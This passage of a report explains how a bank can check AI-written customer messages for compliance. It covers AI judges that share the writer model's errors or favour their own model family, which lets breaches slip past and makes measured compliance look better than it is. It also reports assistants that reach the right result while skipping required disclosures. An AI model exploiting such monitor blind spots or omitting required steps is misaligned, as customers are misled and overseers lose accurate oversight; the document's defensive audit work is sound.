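### When the judge shares the writer's blind spots

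How much a second check reduces the 750 misses depends on how much its errors overlap with the first check's. If it also has a recall of 85% and its errors are independent of the first check's, it will miss 15% of the 750, or about 113. If it makes exactly the same errors, it will catch none of the 750.

Language models' errors are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

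*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for panels of judges. Nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. The task was to judge how one sentence relates to another in meaning, so the figure may differ for financial messages, but a bank that uses nine judges shouldn't assume it is getting nine independent checks.

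A model that judges messages may also be too lenient when the model that wrote them belongs to the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models choose between pairs of answers. Each family favoured answers from its own members by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, after allowing for the answers' quality. This study measured preference rather than missed breaches, but Kim and colleagues found that judges also overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own provider, because they marked wrong answers as right when they would have made the same mistakes.

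Shared errors can distort the measurement of breaches as well as the check meant to stop them. Suppose the bank uses a second AI judge to find breaches among the released messages, and staff remove its false alarms. The judge had a recall of 85% in tests on ordinary breaches. But a similar model has already missed the 750 breaches that remain, and the second judge finds only 20% of them, or 150. Dividing by 0.85 gives an estimate of 176 breaches, less than a quarter of the true number. The bank's compliance would look much better than it is because both models missed many of the same breaches.

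Random human audits avoid this problem. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference* simulated judges with strongly correlated errors, and judges that all failed together on about 8% of items. The method's estimates remained valid in both cases because they rely on human checks of a random sample. Worse judges only increase the number of human labels needed.

Human reviewers make errors too. If they wrongly call one compliant message in 1,000 a breach, these mistakes will outnumber the real breaches in a sample where the true rate is 0.08%, so a second reviewer should check every apparent breach. Some disagreements will remain, since the experts who labelled FinGuard's test set at first agreed on only 87% of cases. The bank may therefore have to report a range, particularly for balance, from the rate of breaches that all reviewers recognise to a higher rate that includes disputed cases.

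### After the model changes

A sample of messages describes only the system that produced it. If the supplier updates that system, the bank's result is out of date, and the bank may not know. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that suppliers can change a hosted model's weights or safety policies without changing the address their clients' software connects to. As a result, according to *Silent Updates* (2026), a firm may be using a different model from the one its compliance documents describe.

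Repeating the full sample after each update would be expensive. With 12 updates a year, it would mean reading almost 36,000 messages. A cheaper first step is to keep a fixed set of customer requests, run them through the old and new versions, and compare. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure, the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes:

D = Pr[old outcome ≠ new outcome].

The outcome might be an answer, a refusal or a transfer to staff. If 60 of 2,000 stored requests have a different outcome after the update, D, the share of requests whose outcome changed, is 3%, and staff can read those 60. A change may be an improvement, for example if the assistant now answers a harmless question it used to refuse.

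This measure misses changes within an answer. If the new version still answers every question about the Growth ISA but no longer mentions that the fund can lose value, D is zero. The bank therefore also has to run its output check on both sets of answers and have people read some of them. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends that firms automatically block an update that fails such tests. The bank can do this only if its supplier lets it keep using the old version for a while, so it should ask for that in its contract.

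Updating the judge can also change the share of messages it flags. If that share rises from 3.4% to 5% in a week, the writing may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. The bank can tell which by running each new version of the judge on the same set of messages that people have already labelled. Pinterest does this, and Dobi and colleagues consider it essential because individual models' recall differed by more than ten percentage points. Pinterest also uses a fixed model version where it can and treats a sudden rise in violations as suspect until people have checked the items that caused it.

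### What a bank can prove

For some rules, the bank can check every message instead of a sample. Ordinary code can search each message for a required sentence and compare each figure with a database. These tests give the same answer each time, and a computer can easily run them on a million messages. The table separates what a bank can establish for each message from what it has to estimate.

| Rule | What the bank can prove for every message | What it can only estimate |
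|---|---|---|
| Required wording | The exact sentence is present | How often the system fails to recognise that a message needs it |
| Factual accuracy | Each figure in a fixed slot matches the bank's records | Errors in free text and in the records themselves |
| Overall balance | Nothing beyond its separate parts | How often reviewers would find the message misleading |
| Suitability | A completed assessment is on file and fixed limits are met | How often the recommendation suits the customer |

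Compliance is easiest to prove when the bank controls the structure of the message. For example, if code inserts the past-performance warning into every Growth ISA email, the bank does not have to estimate how often it is missing. The bank would still have to measure recall if a model decided whether the warning was necessary. Automated reasoning has the same limit, because it relies on a language model to translate the answer into logic.

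A correct proof shows only that a message follows the rule as the programmer wrote it. "Returned 9% a year" can match the database exactly and still hide two losing years. The bank could turn part of the balance standard into provable rules, for example by requiring every message that states a return to also give the return for each of the last five years. But some messages will satisfy every such rule and still mislead, and only a reader can find them.

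If a bank can prove that some of its messages comply, it also needs a smaller sample to check the rest. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) shows that, for software, the number of tests needed falls in proportion to the share of cases that a proof leaves uncovered. If fixed templates produce 80% of the bank's messages and all of those comply, the overall violation rate will be below 0.1% as long as the rate among the other 20% is below 0.5%. A sample of about 600 messages from that 20% with no violations is enough to show this. Proof may be the only option for extremely rare failures, because showing by sampling alone that a program fails less than once in a billion runs would take three billion tests without a failure.

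The saving depends on the templates being right. Code can prove that a template's figures are current, but whoever approves it has to judge whether it is balanced, and FINRA's 10% figure shows that approved text often has faults. With only a few dozen templates, though, several people can read each one closely.

### Monitoring what happens to customers

A bank can also track what customers do after they receive its messages, such as complaining, moving their money back within a month, or calling to ask what an email meant. The case for this is strong, because the Consumer Duty is about outcomes, and the FCA's savings trial showed that reviewed text can still lead people to the wrong account. Tracking outcomes can also reveal problems that nobody thought to write a check for, and it doesn't depend on an LLM judge.

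Complaints are a poor way to find rare breaches, though. Suppose a fifth of the 750 customers who received a non-compliant message acted on it, and one in 20 of those later complained. The bank would receive seven or eight extra complaints. If it normally gets one complaint for every 1,000 messages, it already has about 966, and chance alone could easily change that number by 60 from one year to the next. Pinterest has much more data, but according to Dobi and colleagues, confirmed user reports there track the true rate of violations only weakly.

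An assistant can also reach the right result while breaking a rule. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in banking, insurance and four other regulated fields, and scored the result separately from the process. In one example, a customer reports an unauthorised transaction, and two assistants file identical disputes. Only one tells the customer that the bank also needs written confirmation and where to send it, as US rules require in that case. Across the banking tasks, 94% of attempts produced the right result, but only 6% did so while following every required step.

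Yu and colleagues scored the conversations using fixed rules and an LLM judge, and a single failed item failed the whole attempt. An expert who reviewed 120 of the conversations agreed with 95% of the judge's failing verdicts, which suggests that most of the failures were real under the benchmark's criteria. However, the reviewers were software engineers, and the researchers had used the same conversations to refine the judge. The 6% figure therefore doesn't indicate how often real banks comply, but the study does show that a correctly filed dispute reveals little about what the customer was told.

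Outcome monitoring works much better for problems that affect many customers a little. The bank could send the generated Growth ISA email to a randomly chosen half of its savers and a fixed template to the rest, then compare how many in each group move their money back within a month. If the true shares were 5% and 4%, the bank would need about 6,700 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so a campaign to 40,000 savers is easily large enough.
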